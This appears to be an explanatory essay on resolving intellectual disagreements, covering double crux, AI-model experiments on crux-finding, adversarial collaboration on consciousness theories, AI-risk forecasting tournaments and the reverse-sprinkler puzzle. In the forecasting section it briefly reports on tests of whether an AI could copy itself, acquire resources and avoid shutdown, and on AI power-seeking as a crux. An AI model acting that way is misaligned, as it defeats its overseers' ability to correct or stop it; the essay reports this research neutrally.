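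P(B) ≤ P(C)

Suppose Fay has a credence of 0.9 that the group should study the small model (B) and 0.6 that the mechanisms carry over (C). If C is strictly a crux, these credences are inconsistent. She thinks there is a 40% chance that C is false, in which case B is false too, so her credence in B can be at most 0.6. Additional cruxes lower the limit. If B requires three independent beliefs and she has a credence of 0.8 in each, her credence in B can be at most 0.8³, or about 0.51.

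Lewis predicted that careful people would often break this rule if they listed their cruxes and then stated their credences, and he offered to bet that they would break it in more than a quarter of cases. An atheist, for example, may think that the existence of evil is the best argument against God, but still be more confident that there is no God than that this argument works, because the atheist has other arguments too. Lewis calls a belief like the one about evil a strong consideration, and he thinks people with good judgment usually rest their views on many of these.

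A strong consideration raises or lowers a credence without deciding the matter. Suppose Fay admits that the training of new staff counts for something after all. Her credence in B would be 0.95 if the mechanisms carry over and 0.5 if they don't. Then

P(B) = P(B|C) × P(C) + P(B|not C) × P(not C)

P(B) = 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.77

Here P(B|C) is her credence in B assuming C is true. Her credence in B is higher than her credence in C, and she has made no mistake.

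However, Lewis's rule holds only under the strict definition. Under the usual definition, a crux is a belief whose loss would change a person's mind, which does not require certainty. If Fay's credence in B without C were 0.2, losing C would reverse her opinion. Yet her present credence in B would be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.65, which is above her credence of 0.6 in C. Someone who breaks the rule may therefore have correctly identified what would change their mind.

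Lewis's claim that beliefs influence one another to varying degrees is better supported. One of CFAR's staff agreed, and pointed out that going from 90% to 60% confidence is less of a change of mind than going from 90% to 10%. Sabien's original essay also allows for a person who has eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to change their mind.

Treating influence as a matter of degree also lets two people estimate how much of their disagreement a shared crux accounts for. Suppose Fay and Gus write down these credences:

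| | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanisms carry over (C) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Study the small model (B), if C is true | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Study the small model (B), if C is false | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Study the small model (B), at present | 0.77 | 0.22 |

If Gus adopted Fay's credence in C and changed nothing else, his credence in B would rise to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46, which would close a little under half the gap between them. Even if they learned whether C is true, they would still disagree about B, at 0.95 and 0.7 if C is true and at 0.5 and 0.1 if it is false. They should therefore ask what else divides them before they put much work into settling C.

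Lewis expects double cruxes to be much rarer than cruxes, because a double crux requires both people's views to depend on the same belief. He had bet money with Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but saw no reason for Shulman to do the same, since Shulman's opinion might rest on other evidence. In the alignment dispute over whether rationality has a simple theory, one side likewise rejected a crux that the other proposed.

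Lewis recommends a method he had seen very able philosophers use. Each person offers the considerations that they find most persuasive. They rank these by how much each could change someone's credence, discuss them in order, and move on when they stop making progress. The method sometimes leads them to avoid a double crux. For example, a utilitarian and a deontologist who disagree about euthanasia may both know that their ethical theories explain the disagreement. But neither is likely to give up a whole theory in one conversation, so they discuss a point on which one of them might change their mind.

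He also thinks people should be suspicious when they find a crux. If experts on a question base their views on many considerations, two amateurs who rest everything on one have probably given it too much weight, and may settle it and agree on the wrong answer. A reader of Sabien's chapter describes a similar failure, in which people who knew no medicine searched their own beliefs for cruxes about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, when they should have opened a textbook. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field often have no such textbook, but they can still ask whether people outside the conversation would give the crux as much weight as they do.

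### Disagreeing about which evidence matters

Eli Tyre, who taught double crux for CFAR and had spent much of the previous year developing it, agreed with much of Lewis's critique. He was not convinced that double crux was the best framework for resolving disagreements. But he thought disputes depended on a single consideration more often than Lewis allowed, especially when two people with similar goals were deciding what to do.

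Tyre's explanation is that people often disagree about which evidence matters. Someone may have many reasons to believe that a dropped object accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If they learned that they were standing on the Moon, all of those reasons would become irrelevant, although none would turn out to be false. Their belief has plenty of independent support, as Lewis would expect, but it also has a crux, which is that they are on Earth. People are nearly certain of this, so the crux easily satisfies Lewis's rule, but they would never think to mention it.

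In one of Tyre's examples, a person accepts every argument about the damage that climate change will do but still doesn't care much about cutting carbon emissions. They expect things to get so bad that only geoengineering, a deliberate intervention in the climate, will help, so more evidence of damage could not change their mind. Tyre suggests watching for moments like this, when someone concedes a seemingly decisive argument without changing their view. Other signs are that they keep returning to a point that seems minor or take for granted something that seems astonishing. In a real conversation about open borders, one person was amazed that the other expected immigration to stay almost the same, and the two settled the question with published statistics and a rough calculation.

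The optimist and the pessimist about an AI training method drew different conclusions from the same successes because they disagree about whether failures would show up early. This is their crux, and they can discuss it directly.

Tyre also denied that people need a double crux to make progress. If only one person finds a crux, the two can work on that one. Tyre more often used a one-sided approach, asking questions to understand the other person's intuition, partly because the other person did not have to learn a technique. The extra advantage of a double crux is that the two people end up with a shared understanding of how the facts bear on the claim, as well as an answer.

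### The evidence from workshops

In the handbook, Sabien says that CFAR's attempt to extend the underlying ideas to all kinds of disagreement has "yet to receive formal study". CFAR's evidence came mostly from its instructors' experience. Sabien had used double crux with hundreds of people and thought it plainly useful. Tyre had seen it resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases he could recall were between members of CFAR's own staff. CFAR also collected data from workshop participants. About half found a double crux, and those who found one, or at least a disagreement, tended to rate the conversation as more valuable.

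Lewis objected that such reports would probably be favourable whether or not the technique worked, because the instructors had invented it and the participants had often paid thousands of dollars and enjoyed the company. He noted that complementary medicine has far more satisfied customers, so satisfaction is weak evidence that the technique works.

CFAR made one informal comparison at a workshop. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the group, while Sabien discussed with the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what good ones require. The double crux half later did noticeably better at resolving disagreements. Sabien pointed out that nobody had told the other half to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. That instruction alone might explain the difference. Because there was only one workshop and people from CFAR judged the results,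 the comparison is weak evidence even that double crux as a whole works.

Accounts from people who tried the technique elsewhere are mixed. In *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, the LessWrong writer Raemon reports that it had hardly spread beyond circles close to CFAR, and lists many skills it seems to require, from noticing one's own defensiveness to letting the other person back down without losing face. One reader replied that he had twice tried to discuss a practical question this way and had ended up arguing about how to add up different people's welfare, without making progress, even though both participants were utilitarians.

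Sabien said he would value double crux highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards dropping it if they could find them in only 10% to 25%. The participants' figure of about half is in the higher range, but it depends on what they counted as a double crux, and Lewis's main criticism is that people count too generously.

### Tests with AI models

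In January 2024, developers released a chatbot that guides two people through double crux, because human facilitators are hard to find outside workshops. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* (2024) gives the example of two colleagues who disagree about whether their organisation needs a code of conduct. The bot might help them discover that one thinks an unenforced code does harm while the other thinks it still improves the culture. The developers recommended the bot for people who are building something together. They warned that it was less useful for personal values and for deeply technical or highly abstract topics, which make up much of what researchers in young fields argue about. They stopped hosting it in May 2025 but left the code public.

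Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, ran a controlled test of a procedure based partly on double crux, with AI models in place of people. They took 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. A weaker model acted as judge and picked the answer. In one condition the strong models debated for five rounds, each defending its original answer. In another they looked for the crux of their disagreement in each round, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judge was right 62.1% of the time after the collaborative discussions and 49.2% after the debates. When the two models gave their advice separately, without discussion, it was right 57.0% of the time.

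The judge did clearly better after collaboration than after debate, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching for cruxes, because the debaters were also forbidden to concede. The advantage over separate advice came entirely from one pair of models. With the other pair, the judge did slightly worse after collaboration (56.5%) than after separate advice (59.3%). A judge that always sided with the stronger model in each pair would have been right about 64.6% of the time.

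The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. The judge's mistakes therefore came mostly from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the model that started with the right answer gave it up. Jiang and colleagues could count these traps because they had an answer key. Two researchers in a preparadigmatic field don't have one, so if they talk each other into a mistake, they will see only that they have resolved their disagreement.

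A second experiment is relevant to the third step, where people list their cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name in advance the questions on which their own forecasts would depend. They then had the models make many separate forecasts of the same event, and compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which the two actually differed. The events included 59 college basketball games, for which the models saw all the background reports before naming any cruxes.

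The researchers grouped cruxes that amounted to the same question and counted the groups that contained both predicted and actual cruxes. For the basketball games, 13.4% of groups contained both, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed this gap by about a third. Cruxes drawn from a single finished forecast matched the full set much better than cruxes named in advance, but still missed many.

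Reber and colleagues tested fairly small models, not people, and counted trivial cruxes the same as important ones. But people are also unreliable about their own reasons. The shoppers, for example, explained their choice between identical pairs of pantyhose. Fay and Gus might do better to argue their cases in full and then look for where their arguments diverge, instead of relying on the lists they wrote at the start. People can also get a clearer idea of whether a belief is a crux by measuring how far settling it would move each side's credence, as forecasters have done in a large study of disagreements about AI risk.

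### When nobody can say why

Fay and Gus could both list reasons, but someone asked for the crux of an intuition may not have one or, worse, may invent a plausible one. If Gus simply has a bad feeling about interpretability, he may give a respectable-sounding reason, such as that the mechanisms won't carry over. When the colleague finds the mechanism in the larger model, Gus will still have the bad feeling.

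The failure is still informative. Sabien describes someone who supports school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften class differences. If shown good evidence that dress codes do neither, this person may drop the belief or discover other reasons they had never stated. Gus now knows that his feeling comes from somewhere else and can keep looking for the source.

Sabien admits in the original essay that there is "some form of magic in the search for cruxes" that CFAR had not worked out how to teach. One technique the essay offers people whose position feels too basic to break down is to make a bold claim and notice their own reaction. A supporter of school uniforms might declare that uniforms would halve bullying, feel at once that this is wrong, and notice that a similar claim, perhaps about open bullying, still seems right. This technique borrows from Focusing, a practice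 of attending to vague bodily feelings until one can put them into words.

Another technique is to narrow the question. People tend to answer with slogans when asked whether research matters more than advertising, but they can often say how they would divide the next $10,000 between the two. Interviewers got the neonatal nurses to state their cues by asking about particular infants. Gus could similarly go through particular interpretability projects and say which ones give him the bad feeling. If the feeling is strongest for projects whose results nobody used, he has found a possible crux.

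These techniques work best on intuitions that come from a pattern of experience, and much less well on intuitions about what matters. Raemon found that people who met to practise double crux often discovered that they had opposite feelings about, say, whether preventing suffering matters more than freedom, and made little progress. Others disagreed about how to judge what is true, and ended up back at basic questions about knowledge. Some readers of *Musings on Double Crux* count this as success, since the two people have learned what they really disagree about and can stop arguing about everything else. That is fair if they had been blaming each other's intelligence or motives, but they still don't know who is right, and may need one of the earlier methods, such as reflective equilibrium, to get further.

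When someone can't answer the question "why?", Sabien also suggests asking what they expect to happen. Someone who cannot say why they favour school uniforms can describe the school they expect to see a few years after introducing them, and the description will often contain the missing reason. Similarly, a researcher who distrusts a training method but can't explain why may still be able to say what they expect to go wrong when somebody tries it on the next model.

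## Turning a conflict into predictions both sides accept

People who say what they expect to happen can wait and see who was right, but whoever was wrong can usually find a reason why the result doesn't count. A young field has no accepted standard for rejecting such excuses. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect different results design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count against each of them. Daniel Kahneman championed the method, and he wrote his paper on expert intuition in a similar collaboration with Klein, his opponent on the subject.

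### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

The adversaries first choose a test on which their views imply different results. Each side writes down what it expects and how confident it is. They then agree on what each possible result would mean, including which results would count as a failure for each view and which would be inconclusive. The group usually preregisters the plan by filing a dated copy that outsiders can read, so nobody can quietly change it later. Somebody with no stake in the outcome then collects and analyses the data.

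Fay and Gus did only part of this when they asked a colleague to check whether a mechanism from a small AI model also appears in a larger one. Suppose the colleague finds a similar mechanism that works only some of the time. Fay will be inclined to count it and Gus to dismiss it, so they should have agreed beforehand on how often it must work to count. They should also have stated how likely they thought the colleague was to find it. If Fay says 0.8 and Gus says 0.3, finding it favours Fay's view by a factor of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. Not finding it favours Gus's view by a factor of 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5. Someone who had trusted them equally would then know how far to shift towards either view.

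Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary project of similar size, often because they had to argue at length about methods. They advised others to appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust and to write an agreement that serves "almost as a contract". Most also thought the finished work was better than their other papers, and 27 would do it again. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the sample is skewed towards people with favourable views.

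A joint study can also resolve a conflict by showing that each side is right under different conditions. One scholar said the work had shown "when my collaborator's intuition holds and when mine" does. An early project on Isch and colleagues' list involved Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, psychologists who had published opposite results on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. With a colleague as mediator, they found that each result held under its own conditions and that most of the difference came from the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained why an assigned goal was reasonable, while Erez's had simply announced it.

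### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

The New York Times (2025) cites a survey that counted 29 rival theories of consciousness in 2021. In 2018 a group later named the Cogitate Consortium began planning a joint test of two of the most prominent. According to Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain amplifies and widely broadcasts information about it, with the front of the cortex playing a central part. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters expect this network to lie mainly at the back of the cortex.

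*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes how supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, supporters of integrated information theory and a neutral team agreed on rival predictions and published them in advance. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The study recorded brain activity in 256 people. Of these, 120 had scans that track blood flow, 102 had recordings of the brain's magnetic field, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

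Participants looked for a few targets among images of faces, objects, letters and invented letters. Each image showed its subject from one of three angles and stayed on screen for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The images were large and clear, so neither side could blame a failure on a faint stimulus. Neutral teams collected the data in at least two laboratories for each method. For the scans and magnetic recordings, the teams tuned their analyses on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

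| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | The front of the cortex carries information about an image's category and its orientation | Category yes, orientation almost entirely absent |
| Workspace | The front responds briefly when an image appears and again when it vanishes | Only when it appears |
| Workspace | The front briefly synchronises with areas that specialise in faces or objects | Not on the agreed measure, but partly on an exploratory one |
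| Integrated information | The back carries the content, and adding data from the front doesn't help to identify it | Supported |
| Integrated information | The back stays active for as long as the image is visible | Yes for category, at a few sites, but not for orientation |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout | Only briefly |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing response at the end of an image as the most serious problem for workspace theory. The theory predicts that the workspace updates when an image vanishes, because the person's experience changes. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found it at ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it.

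The most direct problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony. This failure is easier to question, because the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. The theory did pass its test of lasting activity, but the rules were lenient and required the pattern for only one feature of the image.

The paper gives no verdict, leaving readers to weigh the evidence. Supporters of each theory found the results largely favourable to it. Supporters of integrated information theory said the study corroborated their main claim about the back of the cortex. They thought the missing synchrony might have gone undetected because there were too few electrodes, or because it occurs at lower frequencies than they had predicted. In *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, defenders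 of workspace theory stress that the front of the cortex responded when an image appeared, within the predicted window. They give that window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, but the preregistered window was 300 to 500.

Some of these defences may be correct, but both camps had approved the methods before they saw the data and still reinterpreted the results. Some supporters have also changed their predictions. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned follow-up with monkeys and mice, in which workspace theory no longer makes a strong prediction about what happens when an image vanishes. Revising a theory after a failed prediction is reasonable, but the next experiment is then less likely to contradict it.

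Outsiders questioned whether the test was a good one. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper and has a rival theory, helped write an open letter that 124 experts signed. They called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. The psychologist Joel Snyder told The New York Times that other theories could have produced the same predictions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth admired the study but wrote in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) that the predictions concerned how a brain might implement each theory, not the theory's core claims.

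A sister project ran into the same problem. Its paper, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, explains that rival theories in a preparadigmatic field are often meant to explain different things, so researchers may have to add assumptions or settle for a peripheral question to make every theory predict something about one experiment.

Each added assumption weakens the test. Suppose a reader thinks that the response at the end of an image would fail to appear with probability 0.1 if workspace theory is true and 0.7 if it is false. Its absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7 for the theory, which is a heavy blow. Now suppose the prediction also depends on an assumption about where in the brain the response should show up. The reader gives this assumption a 50% chance, and thinks that if it is wrong, the response would be missing with probability 0.7 even if the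 theory is true. The probability of a missing response, given the theory, becomes

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4

and the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.7 = 4/7. The odds on the theory fall by less than half, instead of to a seventh. A supporter who has more doubts about the assumption than about the theory can consistently keep most of their confidence.

Another obstacle is that each collaboration takes years and a lot of money but compares only a few of more than two dozen theories, as *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out. Even so, Cogitate produced a large public dataset and two clear failures that each camp now has to explain. Kahneman, who advised the project, thought such studies could be worthwhile even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other people might.

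### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI experts gave extinction from AI a much higher probability than did superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, usually over a year or two. Neither group persuaded the other much. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, as the consciousness researchers could on their question, so the institute looked for earlier events that ought to change people's minds about it.

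One explanation was that they hadn't talked for long enough, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and *Risk Analysis* later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

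The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing on a forum and writing forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They forecast the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

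| | Median hours | Median forecast before | Median forecast after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release that spring, not because of anything the sceptics had told them. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

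#### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. For each promising one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the long-term risk if it happened. The organisers could then calculate how much to expect each answer to change each person's estimate of the risk, and whether it would bring the two camps closer.

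One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration like this would worry them. Concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. Yet for a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

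Arithmetic explains much of this. Like Fay's credence in her plan, a forecast of the catastrophe (U) is a weighted average of what the person would think with and without the crux event (C). It is therefore at least P(U|C) × P(C), so P(C) can be at most P(U) / P(U|C). If a sceptic's forecast is 0.12% and some event would raise it to 20%, they can give that event a probability of at most 0.12 / 20 = 0.6%. The event would change the sceptic's mind, but they are almost certain it won't happen. The institute calls such unlikely but alarming events red flags, and their low probability gives them little weight in an average. It also notes that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

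The camps also had largely different cruxes. Concerned participants were most interested in whether alignment research would succeed, while sceptics were most interested in lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power. Both camps would learn a lot from hearing that their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably take this as a sign of important new evidence, but relying on peers could also make a whole camp slow to change its view if everyone waits for somebody else.

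#### A disagreement partly about timing

The two camps' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Both camps expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

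The thousand-year question allowed both more time and more kinds of disaster, so the answers don't show which change narrowed the gap. Answers to another question suggest that time mattered more. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, which could leave many survivors, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

Each camp seems to have been right to worry but to have had a different century in mind, which partly dissolves the disagreement. They still disagree about this century, which a government deciding what to do now needs to know about. Some sceptics thought even that difference might not affect policy. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

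#### What has happened since

Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, and nobody seems to have published a tally of those already settled. But some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can be checked. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 review found that superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to AI benchmark results that occurred.

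Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a good reason to give less weight to their dates for other AI milestones. It is a weaker reason to adopt the concerned camp's view of extinction, since participants in the 2023 project did not treat progress in most abilities as a strong crux. A sceptic can accept that AI is improving quickly and still doubt that it will want to kill everyone or be able to. The institute leaves open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100.

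### A wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had tested their own views more directly on the same medal. In late 2021 they were arguing about whether AI would transform the world gradually or in a sudden leap, and they looked for something they would bet on differently. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave a probability below 8% that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

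Both thought gold was unlikely, so neither could be shown flatly wrong. Christiano worked out what each result would be worth, taking the credences as exactly 8% and 16%:

gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour

no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour

A bit is one doubling of the odds, so he called a factor of 2 one bit of credit and a factor of 1.1 about an eighth of a bit. A loss for Yudkowsky should have changed hardly anyone's mind.

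In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Even for this simple bet, he noted confusion in the market's comments over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. He had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that picked out the sixth in 2025. Neither system solved it, and he had said in advance that a gold without it would change his view somewhat less.

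Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, a credence of 67%. Someone who began with 10% in Yudkowsky's view should move to 2:9, or 18%. Christiano had planned updates of a similar size. He had written that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, multiplying the odds by 2.3.

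There are reasons to update less than this. Christiano acknowledged that he had never worked in the field and that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each of them. He came to agree that people could reasonably update very little. A reader suggested updating by a factor of about 1.05.

The result showed that AI could do Olympiad mathematics earlier than Christiano expected, but it was much weaker evidence about whether progress comes gradually or in leaps. When he posted the terms, Christiano had warned that a surprise in theorem proving would not refute his view that progress is continuous in crowded, well-funded areas, because few people had invested in theorem proving and nobody had a trend to extrapolate. He also guessed that most people who worked on deep learning would give a probability higher than 16%. Many of them presumably expected fast but steady progress, and the gold medal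 supports their view at least as well as it supports Yudkowsky's. After the result, one reader of the post admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### Why a settled prediction may change few minds

People do concede when a clear prediction goes against them. Christiano did, and so did Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory. In 1998 the philosopher David Chalmers bet Koch that researchers would need more than 25 years to find where in the brain consciousness arises. Koch conceded in 2023 and gave Chalmers a bottle of Madeira, as Nautilus reports, but he went on supporting the theory. People give up a view after losing a prediction only if the view depended on that prediction.

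Adversaries seldom give up their views. About 34% of the scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Motivated reasoning probably explains some of this. But one experienced arbiter said no one's results had justified a complete change of mind, because the results tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

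Sometimes the dispute is about events too far in the future to test. Yudkowsky named several outcomes he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly collect any winnings until just before the world ended. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve, in Christiano's words, "before the end of days".

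In other cases people can run the test, but it is not a crux for either side. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about near-term AI while disagreeing about extinction. When two people make the same prediction, its success doesn't favor either view (the likelihood ratio is 1), however impressive the prediction is. People may be tempted to test questions that are easy to measure, which are often the ones everyone already agrees on.

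Even a test that favours one side may not close the original gap. In the institute's project, the median sceptic began with odds of about 1:999 on catastrophe and the median concerned participant with 1:3. Raising the sceptic to 1:3 would take a combined likelihood ratio of 333. If each piece of evidence doubled the odds, as the Olympiad result did between Christiano and Yudkowsky, eight pieces would multiply them by only 256. The pieces would also have to be independent, unlike eight mathematics benchmarks beaten in the same year.

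Christiano wished that he and Yudkowsky had a larger set of bets, and making many bets is probably the best remedy where people can find enough of them. Before spending months on any one test, each side should also write down the credences it would hold after each possible result. If these barely differ from their current credences, they may still learn something from the test, but it won't resolve their disagreement.

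The sceptics and the concerned participants also differed about how to reason. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which way of reasoning is better. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts. Researchers can also look at old disputes in physics and mathematics where they now know which intuitions were right.

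## How physicists have resolved conflicts between intuitions

Physicists can sometimes look back at a conflict between intuitions and say which one was right and why. Experiments settled a long argument about a garden sprinkler, and Einstein reconciled two principles by rejecting an assumption that almost everyone had made. Physicists still disagree about what happens at the edge of an old black hole, where nobody can do an experiment.

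### The reverse sprinkler

A common type of lawn sprinkler has two arms bent into an S. Water shoots out of the ends, and the arms spin away from the jets. In the early 1940s, physicists at Princeton argued about which way the sprinkler would turn if it were underwater and sucked water in. Richard Feynman, then a graduate student, recalled that one person would think it "perfectly clear" that the sprinkler would turn one way, and another would be just as sure of the opposite, as Philip Ball reports in *Feynman’s Reversed Sprinkler Puzzle Solved* (2024).

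Jenkins (2003), in *An elementary treatment of the reverse sprinkler*, explains how both answers can seem obvious. Water flows into the arm only if the pressure outside, P₁, is higher than inside, P₂. The outside pressure pushes on the back of the bend, but the open end has no wall for it to push on. If the opening has area A, this leaves a force of A(P₁ − P₂) that moves the arm towards the incoming water. But the water also strikes the inside of the bend, which pushes the arm the other way. People who consider only one of these effects will give different answers depending on which one they consider.

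Jenkins argues that the two forces cancel. The pressure difference gives the water momentum at a rate of A(P₁ − P₂), and the water gives all of it up when it hits the bend. When the flow starts, the arm should briefly turn towards the water, because none has reached the bend yet. After that, no net force should turn it.

This argument assumes an ideal fluid, which has no viscosity (internal friction). Real water loses some momentum on the way in, so Jenkins expected the effect of the pressure to be slightly stronger and the sprinkler to keep turning slowly towards the incoming water. In *Sprinkler Head Revisited* (2009), he reached the same conclusions from the conservation of angular momentum, following the geophysicist Alton Schultz. The water leaving an ordinary sprinkler carries away more and more angular momentum, so the arms must keep gaining it in the opposite direction. In a reverse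 sprinkler with a steady flow, the water's total angular momentum stays the same, so an ideal fluid would exert no torque (turning force) on the arms.

#### Why the early experiments disagreed

Feynman tried the experiment with a large glass bottle and kept raising the pressure until the bottle exploded. His supervisor, John Wheeler, remembered a little tremor at the start and then no movement. Some later experimenters reported no steady rotation, others steady reverse rotation, and others rotation that changed direction. By 1990, the *American Journal of Physics* had received so many conflicting analyses that its editor proposed a moratorium.

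Much of the disagreement probably came from the apparatus. Feynman and several others attached the sprinkler to a flexible hose, which had to twist for the arms to turn, so a weak steady torque would turn the sprinkler only slightly before the hose stopped it. Other experimenters used bearings with enough friction to hide a weak torque. One group avoided this by floating the sprinkler, but its runs were too short to distinguish steady rotation from the effect of the initial push.

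A demonstration at the University of Maryland gave better evidence. Its sprinkler had a nearly frictionless pivot and turned slowly towards the incoming water. If somebody stopped it by hand and let go, it started turning again. The initial push could not explain this, so some torque had to be acting all the time.

#### The experiments of 2024 and 2026

In *Centrifugal Flows Drive Reverse Rotation of Feynman's Sprinkler*, Wang, Sprinkle and colleagues (2024) floated a sprinkler in a tank, with surface tension holding it in place so that it touched nothing solid. A siphon drew water through it at a constant rate for as long as they wanted. After an initial burst, the sprinkler settled into an unsteady rotation towards the incoming water, about 40 times slower than its forward rotation at the same flow rate. A mirror-image sprinkler turned the opposite way, which ruled out causes such as stray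 currents or the Earth's rotation.

To find the cause, they added tiny particles to the water and filmed them in a sheet of laser light. Each arm sends a jet into the sprinkler's central hub. The jets produce a torque because they don't meet head-on, although they seem to point straight at each other. Water swings towards the outside of the bend in each arm, so the fastest part of each jet is off-centre. Wang and colleagues calculated the torque from the measured jets, estimated the drag on the sprinkler, and predicted its average speed well over a range of flow rates.

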